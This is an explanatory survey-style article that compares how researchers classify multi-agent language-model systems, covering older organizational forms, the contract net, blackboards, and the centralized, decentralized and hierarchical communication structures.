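# Classification schemes for multi-agent language-model systems

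## What multi-agent language-model systems are and what surveys classify

A multi-agent language-model system is software in which two or more agents work on a shared task or act in a shared simulated setting. Each agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and returns text, like the one behind ChatGPT. Many of these systems appeared in 2023, and surveys soon began to sort them into types, such as centralized and decentralized, or cooperative and competitive. The meaning of these types depends on what counts as an agent and what the surveys are sorting.

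An *agent* is a language model with instructions, memory and usually tools, running in a loop in which it acts and reads the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the model receives the history of the task so far and picks an action, such as a web search or a command. The environment returns an observation, and the software adds the action and the observation to the history before the model picks again. A *multi-agent system* consists of two or more agents whose outputs affect one another or are combined into one result.

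*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its system with a request for Gomoku, a board game won by placing five stones in a row. Suppose an ordinary script joins a planner, a coder and a tester to handle this request. The script sends the request to a language model with standing instructions (a "system prompt") to act as planner, and the model returns a list of files and rules. The script adds this plan to the input of the coder, which has its own instructions. The coder writes the program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the fault. The tester then receives the plan and the code, writes test cases and finds, say, that the program misses diagonal wins. The script sends this report back to the coder, and the coding and testing repeat until the tests pass or the script reaches a limit on attempts.

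One model can fill all three roles, because the roles differ only in their instructions and in the text each has seen. A script connects the roles by copying text from one place to another. Most of what surveys classify is in this script and the prompts, which set where each role's text goes, what job each role has, and which role decides that the game is finished.

### The systems on which the surveys were built

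Seven projects, all from 2023, recur in the surveys. Most ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

Two of the seven imitate a software company. ChatDev divides the job into design, coding and testing, and splits each phase into subtasks. Two agents discuss each subtask. An instructor says what to do, and an assistant proposes solutions and may first ask for details. Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase, not the conversation. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) uses five roles in a fixed sequence (product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer) and replaces chat with documents in set formats. The agents post these to a shared message pool. Each agent reads the items relevant to its role and starts once all the inputs it needs have arrived. The engineer also runs its own code against tests, retrying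 at most three times.

CAMEL (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) has a simpler design, in which a person supplies a rough idea and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. One agent turns the idea into a specific task. An "AI user" then issues instructions and an "AI assistant" carries them out, until the AI user declares the task done.

Multi-agent debate assigns no roles. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) ask several copies of one model the same question, show each copy the others' answers and ask it for an updated answer. Their main experiments used three copies and two rounds. The copies usually converged on one answer, though the procedure does not guarantee this.

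AgentVerse (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, assembles a new team for each task. A "recruiter" agent writes descriptions of the experts the task needs, and agents given those descriptions agree on a plan. They either merge their separate proposals or have one solver revise its proposal in response to reviewers' criticism. After the agents carry out the plan, an evaluator (a person or another agent) compares the outcome with the goal, and the feedback can change the team's membership for the next round.

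*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) simulates a town of 25 agents with no task to solve. Each agent starts with a one-paragraph identity, keeps a running record of its experiences, draws general conclusions from them and plans its day accordingly. When the researchers told one agent that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, invitations spread through the town over two simulated days and several agents turned up at the right time.

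Unlike the other six, *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is a toolkit for building systems. It supplies ready-made "conversable" agents that send and receive messages and may use a language model, a person or a tool to produce their replies. Developers decide which agents talk to each other, or leave it to a group-chat manager that picks the next speaker and relays its message to the rest. AutoGen therefore has no organization of its own until a developer builds a system with it, which is a problem for any survey that assigns it one.

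Later systems often put one agent in charge. This agent, called an *orchestrator*, divides the work, assigns it to other agents and combines their results. In the experimental "centralized" system that Kim and colleagues tested, the orchestrator follows progress over several rounds, and the workers report to it but cannot message one another. They ran the system on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with tasks that included repairing real faults in public code repositories. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) reports that commercial practice is moving from open-ended chat between agents to explicit workflow graphs. In a toolkit such as LangGraph, the developer specifies the permitted steps, checkpoints and human approvals in advance, and the model makes the local decisions.

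### The channel as the unit of classification

The most explicit formal description in the survey literature comes from Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*. They begin with the single agent, which has a model *m*, an objective *o*, an environment *e*, an input *x* and an output *y*, so that *y* = *m*(*o*, *e*, *x*). The model term covers the network, optional add-on modules and the agent's memory, which for a language-model agent is typically its system prompt. A collaborative system then has this form:

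*output* = *S*(*O*, *E*, *input* | *A*, *C*)

*A* is the set of agents, whose number may be fixed or change during the work. *O* is the set of shared goals, which the designer can divide into one objective per agent. *E* is the environment the agents share, such as a database or a common messaging interface. *C* is the set of collaboration channels, through which the agents turn their separate outputs into joint ones. In the Gomoku job, *A* has three members, *O* is a working game, *E* is the folder of plans and code, and *C* has one channel between planner and coder and another between coder and tester.

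Tran and colleagues classify the channels between agents rather than the system as a whole. They describe each channel by four attributes: its actors (which agents take part), its type (cooperation, competition or a mixture), its structure (for instance peer-to-peer or centralized) and its strategy (whether fixed rules, roles or probabilistic models of the situation govern the exchange). Channels that differ in any of these attributes count as separate. In one of the survey's examples, a debate before a judge, the two debaters share a competitive channel and each has a cooperative channel with the judge, so neither "competitive" nor "cooperative" describes the whole system.

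Classifying individual channels is sensible, but applied strictly it describes a system such as MetaGPT with a list of channels and not a single type. Survey tables have room for only a word or two, so Tran and colleagues' own tables put whole papers under one structure, and different surveys do not always choose the same structure for the same paper.

The equation also has no term for which output is final. It defines the system's output as the collection of what all the channels produce, so if the tester rejects the game and the coder insists that it works, the equation does not specify whose judgement settles the matter. Tran and colleagues do mention decision-making in their text as a part of collaboration, and they treat the ordering of channels separately, under coordination. Kim and colleagues define a system as agents, an environment, a pattern of communication and an "orchestration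 policy". This policy fixes how outputs are combined, whether an orchestrator can override the workers and when work stops. Kim and colleagues classify whole systems, and can do so more cleanly because they built every system they compared.

### Where "multi-agent" begins

All of these definitions assume that agents can be counted. This is easy for people or robots but not for language models, and papers use several different criteria for what makes one agent separate from another.

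The least disputed case of multiple agents is one model running under several prompts. Qian and colleagues define ChatDev's instructor and assistant as the same language model with two different system prompts, and the two are accepted as separate agents. Tran and colleagues' formalism also counts them as two, because it places the system prompt inside the agent's model term. Du and colleagues go further, with debaters that share even the starting prompt and differ at first only in the answers they happen to produce. Instances of the same network therefore count as separate agents when they work from different instructions or histories.

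Self-reflection, in which a model criticizes and revises its own draft, is harder to classify. Kim and colleagues exclude it because they define a single-agent system as having one "reasoning locus", a single sequential loop under one model instance, and self-criticism happens inside that loop. Du and colleagues likewise label reflection "single agent" in their results. But Tran and colleagues give as an example of cooperation a loop in which an actor model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt and a self-reflection model writes advice for the next one. These positions are closer than they look because reflection can be set up in two ways. By the test that makes ChatDev's pair two agents, the critic is a second agent if it has its own prompt and sees only what the script passes to it, but not if it continues the same history. Many descriptions of reflection loops don't specify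 which setup is used.

Voting raises the opposite difficulty because it involves several agents but no conversation. Tran and colleagues call majority voting a straightforward collaboration mechanism, and Du and colleagues label it "multi-agent". Kim and colleagues include an "independent" design in which agents work separately and an aggregator joins their outputs without a vote. This design meets their formal definition, which requires only more than one agent, but fits poorly with their description of multi-agent systems as agents that communicate. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, seem to leave less room for voting, since they distinguish multi-agent systems by diverse profiles, interaction between agents and collective decision-making. A vote among identical copies has only the last of these. The loop in the definition of an agent helps separate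 these cases. Kim and colleagues' independent agents each act and read results before the aggregator combines their outputs, so they qualify as agents, whereas a vote over single replies from one model is closer to repeated sampling.

The choice affects what people conclude from experiments. On grade-school mathematics problems, Du and colleagues report 77% for a single agent, 81% for a majority vote and 85% for debate. Majority voting, in which no agent reads another's answer, accounts for half of the gain, though margins of error of around four points make this split rough. The "Solo" condition in AgentVerse has one agent in the decision stage but keeps the recruiter and the evaluator. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4 solved 83.5% when prompted to reason step by step, 87.2% in the Solo condition and 89.0% with a full group. If the recruiter and the evaluator are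 agents, Solo is already a multi-agent system, and comparing it with the full group measures only the effect of a larger team.

Toolkits can inflate the number of agents too. Wu and colleagues built an autonomous mathematics solver from two of AutoGen's built-in agents, an assistant that uses a language model and a "user proxy" that can run the assistant's code and return the result. AutoGen's documentation would call this a conversation between two agents, but it is one agent with a tool under Kim and colleagues' definition, which is more useful for asking whether a second model adds anything.

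Tran and colleagues also include two techniques that make the term too broad to be useful. A mixture-of-experts model contains several expert networks and a gating mechanism that selects some of them for each input, and the survey treats this as a blend of competition and cooperation. But the experts have no instructions or task history of their own, and they do not take actions and read the results. If they were agents, a single language model of this design would be a multi-agent system. Federated learning trains a common model across many participants, such as phones, without pooling their data. Tran and colleagues call it one of the best-known centralized structures, and it does have a central server connected to the participants. But the server and participants mostly exchange model parameters during training, not messages between agents working on a task. Both techniques belong to neighbouring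 fields, and counting them makes the "centralized" and "mixed" categories look fuller than they are.

### What the surveys sort by

Surveys classify the systems that qualify along a few axes. Structure describes which agents are connected to each other. Guo and colleagues distinguish layered, decentralized, centralized and shared-pool structures, while Arunkumar and colleagues list chains, stars and meshes. Communication describes how agents interact, such as by cooperating, debating or competing. Roles cover what each agent's profile contains and whether a designer, a model or a dataset supplied it. Purpose separates systems that solve problems from systems that simulate a world. Ownership, meaning whether one party or several control the agents, is not a main axis in any of these three surveys. It rarely varied among the 2023 systems, because one developer normally configured every agent.

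## Organizational forms in earlier multi-agent research

Researchers were sorting multi-agent systems into types long before these systems used language models. The agents were mostly specialized programs that tracked vehicles with sensor networks, scheduled factory work or traded in simulated markets. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) describes ten ways to organize such agents and defines an organization as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern a system's behaviour. Several of its terms, including hierarchy, team and society, reappear in language-model surveys, often with a narrower meaning.

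### The ten forms

In a *hierarchy*, agents form a tree in which data travel up and instructions travel down. In the strict version, agents talk only to those directly above and below them. The form suits tasks that divide into subtasks, and it lets large groups work in parallel because each agent deals with few others. It is brittle because if the top agent fails, its replacement must recover the information it held. The top agent also becomes a bottleneck if it receives all the raw data from below.

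A *holarchy* is a looser kind of hierarchy, made of units called holons. Each holon is made of smaller units and belongs to a larger one, like a working group inside a division of a company. A holon takes on tasks from above but decides how to do them. The agent that requests the work therefore needs to know less about how it is done, but the performance of the whole system becomes harder to predict.

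In a *federation*, agents give up some autonomy to a delegate and deal with the outside world only through it. The delegate may match requests to skills, translate between incompatible programs or track progress. Federations are good at combining old and dissimilar software, but the delegate can become a bottleneck.

In a *matrix organization*, one agent answers to several managers. Horling and Lesser describe a sensor network in which every moving target had its own manager. When two targets came near the same sensor, both managers gave it work. This arrangement lets managers share a scarce resource, but their demands can conflict, so the sensor needs a way to rank the demands or pass the dispute upward.

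*Coalitions* are usually flat and short-lived. Agents form one for a purpose, such as buying in bulk, because they can get more together than separately, and the coalition dissolves once that purpose no longer exists. Self-interested members must also agree on how to divide the gain. The benefit may be too brief to justify the effort of setting up the coalition.

The members of a *team* have agreed to pursue a common goal and try to maximize the team's result rather than their own. Some team systems record this agreement explicitly. In STEAM, which Milind Tambe published in 1997, an agent that selects a team task announces it and waits until every participant has committed. After that, a member that finds the task finished, impossible or irrelevant must tell the others before it acts on the discovery. Explicit commitments help a team cope with events its designers did not foresee, but require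 more messages.

*Congregations* last longer than coalitions and have no single goal. Agents with similar or complementary abilities gather so that each can find partners without searching the whole population. Members come and go, and each seeks its own long-term benefit. The drawback is that an agent's best partner may be in another congregation.

A *society* is open to agents of different designs and goals, and it can outlast all its members. A set of rules, or "social laws", governs how the agents interact. These rules might fix a currency, a communication protocol or, for robots sharing a floor, a traffic code. Penalties may enforce the rules, and a new agent may have to negotiate a contract before it can join. Shared rules make it easier for unfamiliar agents to deal with each other, but agents need extra abilities to follow them.

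*Markets* are often open too. Buyers and sellers trade goods, tasks or computing time, and a seller or an auctioneer picks the winning bid. Participants accept the outcome but keep authority over their own actions. Markets allocate resources well. However, bidders can collude, and the winner can be hard to compute when bids cover bundles of goods.

A *compound organization* uses several forms at once. The same agents might have one structure for control, another for data flow and a third for finding partners. The whole inherits the strengths and weaknesses of its parts, and an agent that belongs to two structures may have conflicting duties.

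The boundaries between organizational forms are not sharp. Horling and Lesser say that a hierarchy with some cross-links and local autonomy is almost interchangeable with a holarchy, and that a very flat holarchy begins to resemble a federation.

### The contract net

Horling and Lesser separate an organization's form from the process that creates it. They discuss one such process, the contract net, in connection with hierarchies, teams and federations. Smith designed it in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) to distribute tasks among computers ("nodes") that have no central controller and share no memory. His example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic. Some nodes have plenty of processing power but no sensors, so they must find sensor nodes to supply signals.

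1. Announce: node 25, a processing node, broadcasts a task. The message gives the type of task and the node's position, says who may bid (nodes with sensors in area A), lists what a bid must contain and sets a deadline.
2. Bid: each sensor node ranks the announcements it has received by the distance to the sender. It waits until just before the deadline of the nearest one and then bids. Node 42 replies with its position and a list of its three sensors.
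3. Award: node 25 chooses a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors, and sends each a contract. Node 42's contract names two of its three sensors.

Node 25 is now the "manager" and node 42 the "contractor", but only for this task. Node 42 could split its job and announce the parts, which would make it the manager of those contracts. Smith calls the process mutual selection because the manager and contractor choose each other. In *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, Davis and Smith (1981) present it as a form of negotiation. Present-day orchestrators, by contrast, usually assign tasks to workers without inviting bids.

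The contract net needs no global view, but Horling and Lesser say this also makes it myopic. A manager may award its task to the one node that another manager needs, even when other bids are acceptable.

Smith's contract net is hard to classify. Smith describes control as distributed, since every node can assign and accept tasks, but he also says that repeated contracting leads to a hierarchical control structure. The system is decentralized if classified by how nodes get their work, but hierarchical if classified by the resulting chain of managers and contractors. Horling and Lesser discuss it under hierarchies.

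### The blackboard

Agents that use a blackboard coordinate through a shared surface instead of addressing one another. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Allen Newell, who in 1962 described workers all reading the same surface. An early working version was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that Lee Erman and colleagues described in 1980. Its specialist modules, called knowledge sources, responded to what appeared on the blackboard and did not call each other.

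In a blackboard system, modules post guesses on a shared board, respond to what other modules post, and revise their guesses. Suppose one module posts a guess that part of a recording contains certain syllables. This triggers a vocabulary module, which posts two words that would fit. Those words trigger a grammar module, which rules one of them out, and the first module may then revise its guess about the syllables. No module needs a record of which others exist, and the order of work depends on what is on the board.

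Horling and Lesser's ten forms do not include the blackboard, although Lesser co-authored the Hearsay-II paper. The omission makes sense because a blackboard defines how agents exchange results, but not who has authority, how long the group lasts or who may join, so a team or a hierarchy could use one.

### No best organization for every task

Horling and Lesser report that researchers generally agree no single organizational form suits every situation, and that some doubt a perfect form exists for even one situation. This is because each form involves trade-offs.

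Mark Fox's 1979 work on hierarchies shows a trade-off in where to place authority. A single top agent can make every decision, the agents with the relevant information can decide, or each division can control its own product. The top agent has the widest view, but only if the information reaches it. Sending everything up overloads that agent, while summarizing on the way up may lose a detail that the decision needs. The right place for authority therefore depends on how much information the task produces and how much detail each decision requires.

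Horling and Lesser describe experiments that show similar trade-offs. Yadgar and colleagues (2003) arranged thousands of simulated sensors under hierarchies of different heights. Short hierarchies gave more accurate results because the data was merged fewer times, but tall ones greatly reduced the load on each agent. Brooks and Durfee (2002) varied the number of congregations in a simulated market for information. Smaller congregations took fewer resources to run but gave their members fewer partners to choose from, and an intermediate number of congregations produced the most value.

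Both experiments varied depth or group size within one form, so they provide less evidence about the choice between forms. For a comparison between forms, Horling and Lesser point to Malone and Smith's 1988 work on hierarchies and markets. Kim and colleagues also found that the best structure changed with the task, so the general claim has held up so far with language models.

### What language-model surveys kept

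Of the language-model surveys discussed here, *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to Horling and Lesser's older catalogue. It sorts systems into five "communication architectures", each with a rough counterpart in that catalogue.

| Label in Yan and colleagues | Meaning | Example they give | Closest older form | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Peers with no central oversight | Multi-agent debate | Network organization, a loose pattern of links with no overall design | Whether the links last beyond one task |
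| Hierarchical | Upper layers supervise and lower layers carry out the work | ChatDev | Hierarchy | The level at which each decision is made |
| Team | Groups of agents with specialized jobs | MetaGPT | Team | An explicit commitment to a joint goal |
| Society | A simulated social world with shared norms | Generative Agents | Society | Open membership and enforcement of the norms |
| Hybrid | A mixture of structures | ChatSim, which builds driving simulations | Compound organization | Separate structures for control, data and finding partners |

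The meaning of "team" has changed the most. Horling and Lesser define a team by its members' agreement to pursue a common goal, while Yan and colleagues define it by specialization. MetaGPT's product manager and engineer agents have different jobs, but neither commits to the project or has a duty to warn the others if it becomes impossible.

The term "society" still implies norms, but it no longer implies that the system is open to new agents. Generative Agents defines all the residents of its town in advance, so no newcomer has to learn the rules or agree to them. Researchers now use the label mostly for systems meant to simulate social life.

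Yan and colleagues introduce hybrids in almost the same words that Horling and Lesser use for compound organizations, but the hybrids mainly combine supervision from above with collaboration between peers. Horling and Lesser's older idea that control and data can follow different structures within one system is more useful, because it allows for an agent that receives everyone's messages but has no authority over anyone.

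The remaining forms have no label of their own in the scheme. Competition, which defined the market, becomes a separate axis called the communication goal, and the blackboard becomes a "communication paradigm". This is an improvement in one respect, because Yan and colleagues can list MetaGPT as both a team by architecture and a blackboard system by paradigm. With a single list, they would have to choose one.

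Most other surveys use only two to four shapes of communication graph. Kim and colleagues give the most exact definitions, as sets of links. Besides the independent and centralized designs already described, they define a decentralized design, in which every agent is linked to every other, and a hybrid, which adds some links between workers to the centralized design.

Several of the older forms have the same pattern of links but differ in how much authority the central agent has. A manager with five subordinates, a delegate with five federation members and an auctioneer with five bidders are each at the center of a star. The manager can give orders, the delegate has only the authority that the members ceded, and the auctioneer cannot make anyone bid. Kim and colleagues include authority in their orchestration policy, but they pair each pattern of links with one policy, so no two of their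 four labels have the same links but different authority.

### Whether the lost properties matter

There is a reasonable case for dropping duration and membership, which, like ownership, rarely varied among the early language-model systems and so were of little use for sorting them. Horling and Lesser partly support this, although they use duration to distinguish coalitions from congregations. They argue that a pattern of interaction counts as an organization even if it exists for a single task, because much of its purpose and many of its qualities stay the same. Graph shapes are also easy to test. Kim and colleagues could change the links while holding the tools, prompts and computing budget fixed, which would be harder to do with norms or commitments.

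The case against the older mechanisms is weaker because it applies to their message formats rather than to how they coordinate agents. Kim and colleagues say that blackboards and similar mechanisms assume structured messages rather than natural language, which limits their direct use with language models. Yan and colleagues similarly criticize the fixed vocabularies and brittle parsers of the formal languages that earlier agents used for contract nets and auctions. Both are right about the old encodings. The nodes in Smith's contract net shared a simple formal language, and the user had to add terms such as "SENSOR" for each new problem. But a language model can read an announcement in plain English and write a bid in reply, so the sequence of announcing, bidding and awarding does not depend on a formal language. In 2023, MetaGPT also used a shared message pool, which resembles a blackboard.

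Several later designs have used blackboards again. Qi and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Han and Zhang in which agents have no direct contact, and DeLM (Mao and Mirhoseini, 2026), in which agents write typed notes into a context they all read. Their own system, ScaleMAS, gives agents a common datastore where they can publish messages, search for them and visit them by address.

In one example, the agents must identify a pastor in West Africa from scattered clues. One agent publishes a candidate answer, then a second message that confirms one clue and cites that answer. Another agent finds the second message through a search, follows its citation to the candidate answer, and publishes a conclusion that cites both.

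Agents post messages much as they did on the older blackboard, but the rest of the cycle has changed. Nothing triggers an agent to search, so each agent chooses when to do so. Agents cannot revise messages, so they make corrections by posting a new message that cites the old one. Each message has fields for the subtask, the result, a short rationale and the references, but these fields hold ordinary text, so messages can be structured and still use natural language.

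The results suggest that the main obstacle is how much each agent has to read. Qi and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on questions that require searching a large collection of web documents. Eight ScaleMAS agents answered 60% of the questions, while sixteen DeLM agents answered 26% with a similar amount of computation. Four agents that did not communicate answered 38%, so DeLM's plainer blackboard did worse in this test than no communication. Qi and colleagues attribute this to DeLM's shared context, which grows with the group and which every agent must read. A ScaleMAS search returns at most eight messages and favours those that other agents have cited. When the researchers removed citations from the ranking, the eight agents' score fell from 60% to 41%.

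With four agents, ScaleMAS scored 55%, and 47% when each agent could read only its own messages. About half of its lead over the agents without a datastore therefore came from having somewhere to keep notes rather than from sharing them. Qi and colleagues ran the competing systems themselves and counted a question as answered if any agent got it right. The scores therefore measure whether any agent found the correct answer, not whether the group could settle on it, which would require a decision structure that ScaleMAS does not have.

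The same experiments suggest that membership is worth tracking even when one developer owns every agent. Qi and colleagues had agents work on formal algebra proofs and made them miss steps at random. When each agent missed four steps in five, a group of eight still solved 22% of the problems, compared with 2% for one agent. AOrchestra, which sends every result through a coordinator, lost more than half its score when agents missed only one step in five. This loss is what one would expect from Horling and Lesser's warning about the top of a hierarchy.

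The label "decentralized" would not have predicted how a failing agent affected DeLM, which has no coordinator. On a task of finding contradictions in software documentation, one permanently failing agent pushed DeLM's score below 1%, while ScaleMAS's score barely fell. DeLM never scored above 7% on this task, so the size of its drop means little. But Qi and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that its score fell because DeLM divides the task into parts, and an error at that stage can affect the whole group. In ScaleMAS no agent has an assigned part, so the others do not have to wait for one that has failed.

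## Centralized, decentralized and hierarchical organization

Most surveys of multi-agent language-model systems describe their organization as *centralized*, *decentralized* or *hierarchical*. Roughly, a centralized system has one agent in the middle, a decentralized system has agents that deal with each other directly, and a hierarchical system has agents arranged in levels. Some surveys use these terms for the paths that messages take, others for which agents have the power to decide, and several mix the two.

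### The survey definitions

Guo and colleagues define their labels by who talks to whom. In a *layered* structure, agents exchange messages primarily within their own layer or with adjacent layers. In a *decentralized* structure, which is common in simulated worlds, agents message each other directly. In a *centralized* structure, one or more central agents coordinate communication, and the others interact primarily through them. In a *shared message pool*, agents post messages to a common store and read those relevant to their profiles. None of the four definitions specifies who decides the final result. The word "primarily" also makes the layered and centralized definitions loose, so a star network with a few links between the outer agents still counts as centralized.

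Tran and colleagues use both criteria. In the text, they describe a centralized structure as a star in which every agent connects to a hub, a decentralized one as peer-to-peer, and a hierarchical one in nearly the same words that Guo and colleagues use for layered structures. In their summary table, however, they classify systems by decision-making authority. A system is centralized if one central agent makes the decisions, decentralized if several agents share them, and hierarchical if its layers have different levels of authority.

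The two criteria conflict on one of the survey's own examples, the debate before a judge. The debaters address each other directly, but the judge settles the debate. The table lists this system as decentralized, which fits the peer-to-peer description in the text but not the table's own definition.

*Large Language Model Agent* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) classifies systems as centralized, decentralized or hybrid, which it says differ in decision hierarchy, communication topology and task allocation. In a centralized system, a controller allocates tasks and integrates decisions, and the other agents can communicate only with the controller. The controller can be a person, as in Coscientist, a system for running scientific experiments. In a decentralized system, agents interact directly, either in conversation or by revising a shared output after seeing only each other's finished decisions.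 A hybrid system combines the two. The paper has no separate hierarchical label because it describes centralized control as a form of hierarchical coordination.

Two other surveys mix the criteria. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, defines each label by both control authority and communication flow. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines centralized and decentralized organization by communication, but hierarchical organization by management. In a hierarchical system, high-level agents guide and supervise, while lower-level agents carry out the detailed work.

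### Definitions as sets of links

Kim and colleagues write each label as a set of links, *C*. In the list below, *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ stand for any two agents.

- Independent: *C* = {(*a*ᵢ, aggregator) for every *i*}. Each agent sends its result to an aggregator, and no agent hears from another.
- Centralized: *C* = {(orchestrator, *a*ᵢ) for every *i*}. The orchestrator exchanges messages with each worker, and workers cannot message one another.
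- Decentralized: *C* = {(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) for every *i* ≠ *j*}. Every agent can message every other agent.
- Hybrid: *C* = the centralized links plus some links between workers.

The independent and centralized sets are both stars if one ignores the direction of the messages. Messages travel only inward in the independent design but both ways in the centralized one. The formula for the centralized design includes only the pairs from orchestrator to worker, so the return path appears only in the accompanying description.

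Hybrid and decentralized organization can also coincide. If every worker may message every other worker, the centralized and peer links together connect every agent to every other, which gives the same links as in a decentralized organization. Kim and colleagues distinguish the two by allowing only "limited" peer links in the hybrid, but the definition gives no maximum.

The only other difference between Kim and colleagues' centralized and decentralized designs is the orchestration policy, the part of their definition that covers combining outputs and overriding workers. The decentralized design uses consensus, while the centralized design uses a policy they call "hierarchical". Their label "decentralized" therefore means a complete graph with consensus, and their experiment compares combinations of links and policy.

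### Communication, decision and authority

Three properties need separate descriptions. The *communication structure* is the graph of which agents can send messages to which. The *decision structure* is the rule that determines whose output, vote or judgement settles the result. *Authority* is the power to overrule or stop another agent, or to assign it work.

The power to assign work is separate from the power to decide the final answer, though the two are easy to confuse because a manager usually has both. A judge at the end of a debate can decide the answer without being able to give the debaters any work, and a scheduler can assign every task but leave the answer to a vote.

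Researchers drew part of this distinction before language models existed. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (2023) cites a taxonomy of multi-robot systems that separates communication topology from team organization. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, uses separate axes for control, information flow and communication structure, and notes that a system can have a hierarchy of control without routing messages hierarchically. His examples include power grids and oilfields as well as language models.

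Moore's control axis combines who makes decisions with who has authority. He places the contract net at the centralized end because the manager awards the task, even though the manager cannot force any node to bid.

### Four test cases

Each of the following systems is simple to build, and each causes trouble for at least one of the definitions.

| Case | Communication structure | Decision structure | Authority | Label by communication | Label by decision |
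|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hub that only relays messages | Star | Agreement among the members | None at the hub | Centralized | Decentralized |
| Peers under one agent with a veto | Complete graph | The group proposes and one agent can refuse | One agent can overrule the rest | Decentralized | Partly centralized |
| A star whose members vote | Star | Majority vote | None needed at the hub | Centralized | Decentralized |
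| A shared message pool | Depends on who reads what | Open | Open | A category of its own, or none | Undetermined |

AutoGen's group-chat manager, which Zhu and colleagues class as centralized, can work as a simple message relay. The developer chooses whether the next speaker is picked by a language model, in fixed rotation, at random or by hand. Under fixed rotation, the manager has no discretion, and every agent reads every message, as in an open discussion. When a language model picks the speaker, the manager has some authority, because it can keep calling on one agent and leave another silent. Under either setting, the agents form a star, connected only through the manager. With fixed rotation, the manager does not meet Luo and colleagues' definition of centralized, since it neither allocates tasks nor integrates decisions. They list AutoGen's group chat as decentralized, but it hardly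 meets that definition either, because the agents have no direct links.

Suppose four agents draft a report in open discussion with a fifth, a compliance checker that can veto any draft. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, this system is decentralized. The checker's power is limited because it can't write a replacement draft or tell the other agents what to do, but repeated vetoes could steer the group towards whatever it will accept. Moore describes this kind of hierarchy, which exists in control but not in message routing. None of Kim and colleagues' four designs matches it, because their policy allows only an orchestrator to override other agents, and their complete graph has no orchestrator.

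In the voting star, the hub sends a question to the members, collects their votes and announces the majority. Moore counts voting among the mechanisms of decentralized control, while Kim and colleagues list it as one way for an orchestrator to combine outputs. Both descriptions can apply, because the members share the decision even if their messages pass through a center. Although the hub has no casting vote, it may still influence the result, because it words the question and, if the members cannot message each other, controls which arguments each of them sees.

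The shared message pool is the hardest structure to classify. Its storage is central, but the pool is not an agent and does not make decisions. Zou and colleagues therefore classify it as a "communication mode", alongside conversation and observation, rather than as a structure. This works better because the pool alone does not determine which agents receive whose messages. In MetaGPT, each role reads what it needs from earlier roles, so messages travel roughly along a chain. If every agent read everything, the same pool would work like a complete graph.

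Control over a pool can vary just as much. Moore calls the blackboard a typical top-down pattern in which higher-level modules post plans and lower-level agents follow them. A blackboard can be used this way, but the modules in Hearsay-II gave each other no orders. A pool centralizes control if an orchestrator posts tasks that other agents must take, or if one agent decides who can read and write. Zou and colleagues mention access control only as a way to avoid conflicting information and inefficient retrieval, but it also gives the agent or developer who sets the permissions power over the other agents.

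Zhu and colleagues credit selective reading from the pool with halving MetaGPT's use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. MetaGPT used 124.3 tokens per line of code and ChatDev used 248.9. This comparison cannot isolate the pool's effect, because the two systems also differ in their roles and documents. In addition, ChatDev's agents talk in pairs rather than broadcasting every message to all agents.

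### Five agents in four structures

For example, five agents, A to E, can be connected by two-way links in a star, a chain, a tree or a complete graph. In the star, A has a link to each of the others. In the chain, the links run A–B–C–D–E. In the tree, A has links to B and C below it, and B has links to D and E below it. In the complete graph, every pair has a link.

In the table below, the "longest path" is the largest number of links a message must cross between any two agents when it takes the shortest route. If one of the five agents fails, the remaining four form six pairs. The last two columns show how many of those pairs can still reach each other, directly or through other agents.

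| Structure | Links | Longest path | Worst single loss | Pairs in contact after the worst loss | Average over all five possible losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 4 | 2 | A, which leaves four isolated agents | 0 of 6 | 4.8 |
| Chain | 4 | 4 | C, which leaves two separate pairs | 2 of 6 | 4.0 |
| Tree | 4 | 3 | B, which isolates D and E | 1 of 6 | 4.4 |
| Complete graph | 10 | 1 | Any agent, with no break | 6 of 6 | 6.0 |

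The star has the worst outcome if its hub fails, but on average it does better than the chain and the tree. Tran and colleagues warn that a centralized system might collapse if its central node fails, as happens in this example, but losing any one of the other four agents leaves the rest in contact. The average somewhat overstates how well the star does, because it assumes that all agents are equally likely to fail. Zhu and colleagues point out that a supervisor's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, fills up as agents are added and the conversation grows. The hub may therefore be the agent most likely to fail.

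Tran and colleagues also say that failures at the edge of a hierarchical system can bring the system down. This does not follow from the links between agents, since the tree stays connected if C, D or E fails. The claim is true if the failed agent did work that no other agent can do, but in that case it is also true of the other structures.

In a complete graph, every agent can communicate directly with every other, but the number of links rises quickly as agents are added. Ten agents have 45 links, compared with nine in a star, chain or tree. Much of the added computation goes into reading messages. When one agent in a group of five broadcasts a message, the other four must process it. The drawback of the sparser structures is that some messages must be relayed. In a five-agent chain, a message from one end to the other passes through three agents, and each may shorten or alter it.

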